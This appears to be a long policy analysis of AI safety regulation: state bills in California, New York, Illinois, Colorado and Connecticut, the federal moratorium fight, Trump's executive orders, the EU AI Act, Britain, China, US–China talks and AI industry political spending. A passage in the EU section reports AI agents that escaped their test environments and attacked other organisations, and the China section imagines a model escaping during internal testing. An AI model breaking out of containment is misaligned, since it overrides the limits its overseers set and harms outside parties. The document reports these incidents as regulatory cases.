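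But the companies may have been quieter about SB 53 because it required less of them, in which case their silence was a result of the weaker duties and not a separate reason the bill passed. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by several large technology companies, complained that SB 53 "does not impose any meaningful safety duty". *Three Calls* treats this complaint as proof that the industry got what it wanted, but the committee's record shows that the group opposed the bill.

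The last explanation is federal inaction. Newsom mentioned the absence of a federal framework in his signing message, but Congress hadn't passed one in 2024 either, and he had already said in his veto message that this might justify a law for California alone. The presidency, however, had changed between the two decisions. In 2024 Newsom could point to work by the US AI Safety Institute on national security risks. By September 2025, President Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and his administration had removed "safety" from the institute's name. Federal inaction gave Newsom a better argument for signing, but it doesn't explain why the bill had no audits.

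SB 53's weaker duties best explain why it passed and SB 1047 failed. They met one of Newsom's objections and gave the companies less to fight. The report helped determine which duties survived. After the veto, Dean Ball, whose private certification plan is described above, suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller parts and considering audits, transparency and whistleblower protection separately. SB 53 kept transparency and whistleblower protection. Some disappointed supporters of SB 1047 had warned the industry that its next deal would be much harsher, but California's next law was milder.

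### New York's redrafted bill

New York is a partial test because its governor faced a similar bill but had not commissioned a comparable report. The RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, required large developers to adopt safety protocols and prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties for repeat violations could reach $30 million.

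Governor Kathy Hochul of New York had an option that Newsom did not use. She could agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promised to pass specified changes in the next session. A sponsor who refuses the changes risks a veto, so a New York governor can rewrite a bill after both chambers have approved it.

According to *Three Calls*, Hochul crossed out much of the legislature's text and proposed language that Axios described as "nearly verbatim" from California's law. The sponsors then negotiated some terms stricter than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and penalties can reach $3 million instead of $1 million. But the agreed version no longer prohibits the release of dangerous models. Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

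Two governors thus accepted a duty to disclose after rejecting a duty to make models safe. Hochul didn't need an expert commission of her own, which supports the explanation that the later rules passed because they imposed weaker duties. However, she could copy a finished California statute that had grown out of Newsom's report. A sponsor in another state may benefit from an expert report without commissioning one, if someone has already turned it into law.

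The California law also gave companies a reason to want New York to copy it. A developer that already publishes a framework for one state can use much the same document in another, while a ban on releasing certain models would be a new and much larger risk. Industry pressure may therefore have pushed New York towards California's text, even where companies did not want regulation.

### Illinois and the return of audits

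An Illinois bill, SB 315, requires outside audits, a duty that California dropped. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill in May 2026. According to *Three Calls*, OpenAI had never before endorsed such audits in a state bill. The following month, OpenAI asked for them in its federal proposal.

OpenAI's support for SB 315 is significant because the company opposed SB 1047, which also included audits. But OpenAI hadn't accepted everything it rejected in 2024. An auditor under SB 315 checks whether the developer follows its own framework, not whether the model is safe. *Three Calls* points out that a developer could leave a known risk out of its framework and still pass. The bill also lacks SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, so OpenAI could support the audit without letting a state official decide whether it may release its next product.

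The Illinois case suggests that a weak first law need not prevent a stronger second one. Developers that already had to publish a framework in California had done part of the work that an auditor would check, so they may have objected less to an audit requirement, as expected in the discussion of veto players. But companies may have supported the Illinois bill because they hoped its audit requirement would become the national standard before anyone demanded a tougher one.

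### Two laws that reached further

Colorado's and Connecticut's AI rules extended beyond frontier developers. In May 2024 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The law applied to the developers of these systems and the businesses that used them. Polis signed it with reservations and asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect.

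In August 2025 legislators postponed the start of Colorado's law from February to June 2026, and in May 2026, after lawsuits, they replaced it before it took effect. Opponents had failed to stop the governor from signing it, but the distant start date gave them two more years to lobby and sue. The law's subject may also have helped them, because ordinary employers and banks could expect costs under it, whereas SB 53 imposes its main duties on a handful of companies.

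In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont's change of position mattered more than the consistent opposition of the trade group CCIA. State Senator James Maroney got a broad AI bill through the Senate in 2024 and again in 2025. Both times it died in the House after Lamont made his opposition clear, so he never had to veto it. In 2026 the legislature passed another broad AI bill, SB 5, and Lamont signed it even though CCIA had asked for a veto.

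In Connecticut, as in California, a governor who had resisted earlier AI bills later accepted one. Connecticut is a less useful comparison because its bills covered so many subjects. A governor may sign a broad bill for its rules on children or employment while caring little about the clauses on advanced models.

### The 99 to 1 vote

A clause in the tax and spending bill that the House passed in May 2025 would have put all these state laws at risk by barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money, partly because the special procedure for budget bills limits them to matters of spending and tax. The procedure also let the bill pass with a simple majority, so opponents could not use the usual 60-vote requirement to block it.

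The clause banning state AI regulation united opponents who agreed on little else about AI. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the House version, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate leaders to remove the ban. These officials wanted to keep their own powers. Child-safety groups feared that the ban would override laws protecting children online, and unions feared it would stop states from protecting workers. Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon distrusted the technology companies that would benefit.

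Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, also had a local interest, because her state had passed a law to stop AI companies from copying musicians' voices. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on children and artists, but withdrew her support when critics told her the exemptions were too weak. She then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

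The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Once the compromise had collapsed, the ban could not survive, so its supporters had nothing to gain by defending it. Even Cruz voted to delete it, so the vote doesn't show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate frontier AI. Better evidence comes from the days before the vote, when a few Republicans denied Cruz the majority he needed. Governors and attorneys general were especially helpful to them, because a Republican senator could oppose the ban by defending his own state's government without supporting any particular AI law.

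The ban's defeat also affected SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months later. A federal ban would have left California unable to enforce the law. The coalition against the ban was easier to assemble than one for a federal safety law, because its members only had to agree to oppose the ban.

### Executive Order 14365

Another attempt in Congress to override state AI laws, through the annual defence bill, had failed by early December 2025. On 11 December, President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

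The order could threaten states but not cancel their laws, because only Congress or a court can do that. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, answered that "an executive order can't block the states". To win a case, the task force must persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. One argument is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states.

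The funding condition may put more pressure on states than lawsuits, since a state can lose money without losing in court. *Three Calls* puts the broadband programme at $42 billion and California's share at $1.8 billion, but these figures overstate the penalty because the order's condition applies only to money left over after states have paid to build networks. The condition's effect also depends on how much a state wants the money and whether a court would let the department attach a condition that Congress had just rejected.

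New York tested Trump's order about a week after he issued it, when Governor Hochul signed the state's law. In Utah, a bill died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it. Federal pressure on states seems to work better through party loyalty than through the order's legal powers, though two cases are too few to be sure. A Democratic governor who defies Trump may even gain support from her own voters.

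### The order that Trump postponed

In May 2026 the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, then called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Some commentators concluded that three phone calls had ended American AI safety policy. Established news organisations confirm part of this story.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks all spoke to Trump between Wednesday evening and the morning of Thursday's planned signing. Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, warned that a voluntary review of new models could become compulsory. According to the Washington Post's account, relayed in Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, he also argued that a future president could use the system against companies. Officials replied that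 the order would not bind a future president anyway.

The evidence for Sacks's part is better than that for the other two calls. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk said he spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. One of Axios' sources said Trump simply hated regulation. If so, the callers may only have encouraged him to do what he already wanted.

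Trump signed a version of the executive order on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. Its text was nearly identical to a draft leaked in May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The main known change was a shorter review period. The limit fell from the original 90 days to 30, much closer to the 14 that some companies had pushed for.

Both versions were mild. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a voluntary framework and states that nothing in the section creating it authorises compulsory licensing. The order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to be covered, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

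The order had support inside and outside the administration. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent belonged to a faction that wanted Trump to sign it. A few days before the planned ceremony, Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president had asked for mandatory testing. The ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software security flaws had also alarmed officials that spring. These pressures may explain why the order survived, but nobody has shown which of them persuaded Trump to sign.

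Frazier and Rozenshtein complain more broadly that there was no reliable process for settling the disagreement. An executive order needs only the president's agreement, so one adviser can delay it with a call that White House staff don't know about. A successor can cancel it just as easily. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order within hours of taking office, freeing companies from its reporting rules. A bill takes longer to pass because more people can block it, but that also makes it harder to repeal.

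### How far the cases support a general rule

In the state cases, the outcome usually depended on what the governor would accept. Newsom and Hochul both received bills with strong duties from willing legislatures, but both ended up signing disclosure laws. Lamont could stop a bill just by saying he disliked it. Sponsors would therefore benefit from learning the governor's objections before making concessions to everyone else. Wiener weakened SB 1047 with amendments in August 2024, and Newsom still didn't sign it.

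Public opposition from companies did not reliably predict whether a bill would pass. Trade groups opposed both California's SB 53 and Connecticut's SB 5, and both became law. The groups may have had more influence on what the laws contained. California's legislators said they had removed audits and reduced penalties in SB 53 in response to the opposition, so the industry's lobbyists weakened the bill even though they did not stop it.

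A bill with mild duties can still fail, as Utah's did. It closely resembled California's SB 53 in its computing threshold, reporting deadline and whistleblower protection, which suggests that the political setting made the difference. California's leaders were Democrats with no reason to please Trump, while Utah's legislature was Republican.

Democratic governors signed the laws in California, New York, Colorado and Connecticut, so these cases are weak evidence of how a Republican governor would respond to the same text. They also leave out the many bills that never reached a governor, which may have failed for more ordinary reasons, such as a committee chair's lack of time.

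A general theory would need far more cases. If each of the four explanations for SB 53 can be present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and the American cases cover only a few. New York is also not fully independent evidence, because Hochul copied a law that Newsom had already signed in California. A state that adopted strong duties without an expert report would be a more informative test, as would one that rejected a disclosure law its governor and leading developers supported.

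## Who can block AI safety rules in the European Union, Britain and China?

Nobody in the European Union has as much power over a bill as an American governor. A British prime minister has more than a governor but hasn't used it on frontier AI. In China, the ruling party decides what the law will be.

### How the EU makes a law

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council, where the 27 national governments sit, must then approve the same text. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which means at least 15 countries containing at least 65% of the EU's population. Opponents with more than 35% of the population can block a law, but only if they include at least four countries.

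The Commission can also withdraw a proposal that the European Parliament and the Council are still discussing. In February 2025 it said it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Parliament added some in June 2023. That November, with negotiations nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy objected and circulated a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish basic facts about their models, at first without penalties.

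The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, but they needed a fourth, even one as small as Malta, to form a blocking minority. The timing also helped them, because Parliament faced elections in June 2024 and a bill not agreed that winter might have had to wait for new members with other priorities.

### Mistral and the compromise

France had a new AI company to protect, Mistral, which was founded in Paris in spring 2023 and hoped to compete with OpenAI. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of Mistral's advisers and shareholders, and he argued publicly against strict duties on models. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, backed by SAP and Bosch. American companies had also lobbied. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system.

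Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, say in passing that Mistral partly captured European regulators. Mistral clearly had access to the French government, but France also had its own reasons for wanting a domestic alternative to American technology. If France would have resisted the duties anyway, Mistral supplied arguments for a position the government already held. The case for protecting a European champion looked weaker after Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024 that included a €15 million investment.

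The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. Few models had reached that level by then, so Mistral could expect to avoid the strictest duties for a while.

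The three governments failed to prevent binding duties but got their scope narrowed. They also got a code of practice, though it is backed by law. France held out until February 2024, when all 27 governments accepted the text. The European Parliament approved it in March by 523 votes to 46.

### The code of practice

The AI Act gives little detail on what makes a test or risk assessment adequate. Independent experts wrote the details into a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

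Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the legal duties apply whether or not a company signs. Meta's refusal did not by itself block any rules, because the company must still show in some other way that it complies. Companies had more to gain from influencing the drafting than from refusing to sign, because the experts who drafted the code consulted them extensively and could soften a requirement without a vote in Parliament or the Council.

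### How delay can undo a vote

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed most of the high-risk rules until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

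The delay needed the same approvals as any other EU law, so Parliament could have stopped it. But the organisations writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines. If Parliament had refused, companies would have faced legal duties without agreed instructions for meeting them. Legislators who had supported the original law could therefore prefer a delay to keeping the original deadline. No one has shown that companies slowed the standards deliberately, but the result suggests that opponents who lose a vote could still block a law by delaying the preparations for it and then citing the lack of readiness.

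The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. But developers have had a transitional period for models they had already released, and the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules until August 2026.

### A regulator with 36 evaluators

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

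Such a fine deters companies only if it is likely enough. Suppose complying would cost this company €100 million. If it expects a 10% chance of the maximum fine, its expected penalty is €60 million and it saves money by breaking the rule. At 20%, the expected penalty is €120 million, so compliance is cheaper. A government can therefore weaken the rule by underfunding the inspectors instead of repealing it. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

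In late August the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, calls the office's earlier approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may reveal problems that a small staff would miss.

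The first hard case concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing anonymous sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies to information requests.

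Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The law generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that a Commission official said the Act can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. If the courts reject this reading, the rules will not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, even if no company has lobbied for that result.

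The US government is the other obstacle. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg warns that formal probes could raise tensions. A threat of tariffs could make enforcement expensive for member states that have no frontier developer. There is no proof that such pressure has slowed these cases. The Commission got its powers only in August, and the novelty of the legal question is enough to justify taking a few months.

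### Britain's missing bill

In Britain, a government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year, but by convention it doesn't reject bills promised in the governing party's manifesto. Labour won the July 2024 election with a majority of more than 150 seats. Its manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not produced such a bill.

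The rules were therefore blocked inside the government, before there was a bill to vote on. Ministers decide collectively which bills get parliamentary time, and a technology secretary has to compete with colleagues who want laws on housing, health or immigration. A frontier AI bill would offer them little visible success. In 2025 members of the Lords held up a data bill for weeks by repeatedly trying to add protections for artists, and ministers could expect the same fight over any AI bill.

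Relations with the United States may have given British ministers another reason to delay their AI bill. In February 2025 Britain joined the US in declining to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, and British newspapers reported that ministers had postponed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. Ministers gave other reasons for not signing, so this evidence is only suggestive.

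The government was also counting on AI for economic growth. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two countries signed a technology agreement and American companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain. A minister proposing new legal obligations for those companies would have had to explain why they would not put the investment at risk. Although Britain had held back on regulation, the US suspended the agreement in December over unrelated trade disputes.

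*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, places Britain among the "middle powers", which depend on a few mostly foreign AI companies and tend to prefer non-binding rules. Britain has Google DeepMind, but its owner is American. A developer could respond to a strict British law by delaying its model releases there, and would lose less than if it left the much larger EU market.

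British ministers may think a law would add little, because the country's AI Security Institute already tests leading models by agreement with their developers. But a developer in a hurry could refuse, and the institute would have no legal power to insist. If the US Congress passed a binding law, British ministers could copy it without fear of being stricter than Washington, so American legislators may be British campaigners' most useful allies.

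### China's bargaining between ministries

No Chinese company can openly campaign against the government in an election or threaten to support another party. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* describes Chinese firms as subordinate to the state, which uses markets where they speed up progress but still sets the overall direction. Ant Group, a payments company, depended on official approval for its record share sale, which regulators halted in November 2020, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech.

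China's government agencies have different priorities. The Cyberspace Administration controls online content, the National Development and Reform Commission plans economic growth, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes industry. Since 2017, the leadership has aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, so a ministry has a strong argument against any rule that it thinks would endanger this goal.

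The bargaining over China's 2023 rules on generative AI is unusually easy to trace because both the draft and the final text are public. The Cyberspace Administration issued the draft on its own in April. The draft would have required developers to ensure that their training data and their models' output were accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. Developers would also have had to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. Chinese academics, lawyers and companies objected.

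Six other agencies, including the two economic ones, joined in issuing the final version in July. It now required developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it dropped the three-month deadline. It also exempted models not offered to the Chinese public. Officials kept the part that mattered most to them, a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion. Nobody outside the government can tell how much of the change came from companies and how much from the economic agencies, which had their own reasons to want it.

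China's government depends on companies to enforce some of its AI rules. Since September 2025, AI-generated content must carry a visible label and another hidden in the file's metadata, and online platforms must check for them because officials could not check billions of posts themselves. Large companies also help write the technical standards behind such rules, so they can influence what compliance requires, although they can't refuse to comply.

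China's AI rules mostly protect social and political order. The generative AI rules exempt unreleased models, so they would not cover an experimental model that escaped during an internal test. This gap resembles the one in dispute in Europe, though other Chinese laws, such as those on cybersecurity, might cover the escape. The leadership could quickly impose a stricter rule on severe risks, because no legislature or court would block it, and could relax the rule just as quickly. After the restrictions of the early 2020s, it gave technology companies more freedom because it needed economic growth.

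### Why governments fear acting alone

If a government restrains its own AI developers, another country may take the lead. American companies face the same problem with each other, but Congress could fine all of them, while no institution has that power over both the United States and China.

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), the physicist and former US energy official Steven Koonin argues that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear or biological weapons. Nuclear weapons need reactors or enrichment plants, which inspectors can visit and satellites can photograph. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. With AI, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in seconds. A government could therefore sign a treaty and break it without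 being detected.

A government would have a strong motive to break an international agreement on AI. Koonin points out that countries missed their climate targets when the costs became visible, and AI offers a military advantage as well as an economic one. He expects democracies to comply in ways that others can observe, while authoritarian governments could choose whether to comply. The agreement would then bind democracies but not their authoritarian rivals.

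Koonin is too pessimistic about verification at the frontier. He writes that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account, but he also acknowledges that a few companies dominate frontier development. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres and chips from very few suppliers, and inspectors could in principle count both. His argument is stronger for smaller models and stolen weights, and it will grow stronger if training gets cheaper.

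He also predicts that doctors, farmers and other beneficiaries of AI would soon force any government to abandon restraint. By Olson's reasoning, AI developers are more likely to lead such a campaign because there are few of them, with doctors and farmers representing it in public.

Koonin still favours confidential reporting by American developers and narrow international agreements where the harm is severe and the legitimate uses are few. His candidates for such agreements include AI-designed biological weapons, attacks on nuclear command systems, and lethal weapons without meaningful human control.

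### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The United States and China have begun with an even narrower step. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system on 20 September 2026 for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a communication channel and a regular dialogue at their summit in Washington that week.

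Such a channel avoids most of Koonin's objections because neither side has to slow down, and both benefit if an escaped AI agent isn't mistaken for a deliberate attack. But its value depends on details that the leaders had not published. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end.

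Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This sounds broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. It would also be hard to verify, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is technically involved.

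Trump's remarks on AI regulation are inconsistent. He told an audience in Shenzhen that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. A country that is behind has an interest in asking the leader to coordinate, so Xi's words are weak evidence that China would accept limits on itself.

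In September Trump had said he would not slow down because America was ahead by "at least a year" and China wanted to stop its progress, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But a long lead also gives a country room for some caution. The fear of falling behind blocks rules most effectively when nobody estimates the delay they would cause. If Trump's estimate is right, a compulsory 30-day review before each release would use up at most about a twelfth of the lead, and less if developers kept working on the next model in the meantime.

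The table treats a government that lacks a veto of its own as an informal blocking actor. Its last two columns are judgements.

| Place | Formal veto players | Strongest informal blocking actors | Likeliest enabling actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council; the Commission for new proposals | France and Germany acting together; the US government | The Commission, which can enforce existing duties without a new vote |
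| Britain | The House of Commons, which the government controls; the Lords can only delay | Ministers seeking growth and investment; the US government | A prime minister who can point to a similar American law |
| China | The party leadership | Economic ministries, supported by large AI companies | The Cyberspace Administration, if the leadership backs it |
| US–China agreement | Both governments; also two-thirds of the US Senate for a treaty | Officials and companies who fear losing the race | Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue |

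## Do lobbying and campaign money change the outcome?

Chinese companies have to persuade officials in private, but American ones can also spend openly on lobbyists and elections. It is hard to tell whether this money changes laws, because donors tend to give to candidates who are likely to win or who already agree with them. Citation Needed's *Elections* (2026), a database of political money from the AI industry, lists 20 congressional candidates who got direct contributions from AI companies and executives but no help from AI super PACs. Sixteen of them already held the seat they were running for. They included the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who were both almost certain to be re-elected and each received a little over $100,000.

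Suppose 80% of the lawmakers who took AI industry money opposed an audit bill and only 40% of the others did. The donors might have changed some minds, or they might have given to lawmakers who already opposed such bills. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would have to compare how the same lawmakers behaved before and after the money arrived, or find some whose funding depended on chance.

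### What lobbying reports leave out

Organisations that lobby the federal government must report each quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, counted 648 organisations that reported lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Meta spent about $24 million.

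The lobbying reports give one total for all issues, so nobody can tell how much of Meta's $24 million went on AI rather than on privacy or children's safety. The number of organisations doesn't show which side they were on, because a hospital group that wants public insurance to pay for AI diagnosis counts the same as a safety group that wants audits. The reports also leave out most advertising and research funding, so they measure only one of the channels of influence described earlier.

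### What companies tell regulators

Companies also send written comments to federal agencies, and anyone can read most of them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to test the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related federal proposals and requests for information. They kept 2,664 after removing, among others, comments under two pages and copies from mass campaigns. A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited, and the researchers checked its accuracy against 101 comments labelled by hand.

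In comments of equal length, companies cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, which suggests that companies leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

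These results fit the 2024 interviews with policy experts. Information overload came up in only one of them as a way companies influence AI policy. But counting citations misses information that only companies have. For example, a developer that tells a regulator about an unpublished test of its own model has nothing to cite, so the count leaves out the test even though the regulator could not have learned about it from anyone else.

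The data also don't fully support the label "honest brokers". Tran and colleagues apply it to civil society groups because those groups cite many kinds of source, but they did not examine how comments used their sources, so they can't distinguish a balanced survey from a one-sided list. In their figures, 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for companies, although Tran and colleagues write that businesses most often refer to their own research. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters, from several types of organisation, produced 55% of the self-citation.

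Many of the proposals have not led to any regulation, so the study could not test whether comments changed the rules. Research on other subjects has produced mixed results. Tran and colleagues cite work that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies did not change the binding text in about two-thirds of the places where they referred to comments.

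*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) examined what organisations asked for in the EU's public consultations on AI. All types of organisation, including companies, expressed concern about AI and supported some regulation. Companies were less worried about harms than other groups and wanted looser rules, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. This is consistent with the late resistance to the AI Act from France and Germany, which had their own AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, to protect. But consultation responses show what companies wanted, which may differ from what they got.

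### An experiment on state legislators

An experiment can show whether persuasion works by randomly assigning the messages people receive. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI policy think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislators. Some received a plain message about AI policy, others expert information or a story. Stories increased engagement, such as clicking on links, by roughly 30% over the plain message, and expert information did about as well.

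The increase is relative, so if 10 legislators in 100 would have clicked on a link in the plain email, about 13 would click after reading a story. Legislators who click may still not vote the way the sender wants. But the experiment suggests that a safety group with little money can get legislators' attention, at least when no company is competing for it.

### Two networks funded by AI money

The 2026 congressional elections tested a far more expensive form of persuasion, campaign spending. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit, including a total for Public First that the group reported itself.

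| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter rules |
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Federal filings account for only part of this spending. According to an Intercept analysis summarised by HR NEWS (2026), the two networks had spent $50.7 million directly on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election by 26 October, about half of the $117 million they claim. Some of the gap is later spending. Much of the rest probably went on items that don't count as direct support for a candidate, such as issue advertising, staff and gifts to other committees. For example, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53,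 according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Both networks have donors the public can't identify. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, held about $50 million in August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), and doesn't have to disclose where the money came from. Public First's nonprofit had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that Public First's nonprofit also received millions from undisclosed donors. HR NEWS relays that Anthropic gave on condition that the nonprofit not spend its money on elections, but such a gift can free other money for campaigns.

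The Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes another complaint against Leading the Future, accusing two of its super PACs of paying suppliers through shell companies to hide how they spend their money. If this is true, the filings would still show roughly how much was spent on each candidate's race, but not which suppliers did the work.

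### Why the win rates can't be compared

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, with two races uncalled at the time of the count. The difference is weak evidence of which network spent its money better, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. A hypothetical network that backs 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning each and eight with a 50% chance each can expect 42 winners even if its advertisements persuade nobody. A second network that backs 17 candidates with even chances can expect 8.5 winners, so if 10 win, it may have achieved more than the first.

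A seat that is safe in the general election can still have a close primary. Fox News reported that Leading the Future planned to spend in three reliably Republican districts where its candidates faced challengers. Trump had already endorsed two of those candidates, including Aaron Flint in Montana. According to the Los Angeles Times, a candidate who lost to Flint blamed $877,000 of advertising for Flint's 30-point victory, but Trump's endorsement might have been enough by itself.

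By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, according to a CNBC article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. The only loser was Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. Filings compiled in Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) show that the network's Democratic arm spent $1.43 million on Jackson, more than on any other candidate it supported. His defeat does not prove that the money was useless either, because a network that spends most on uncertain races will tend to lose its most expensive ones.

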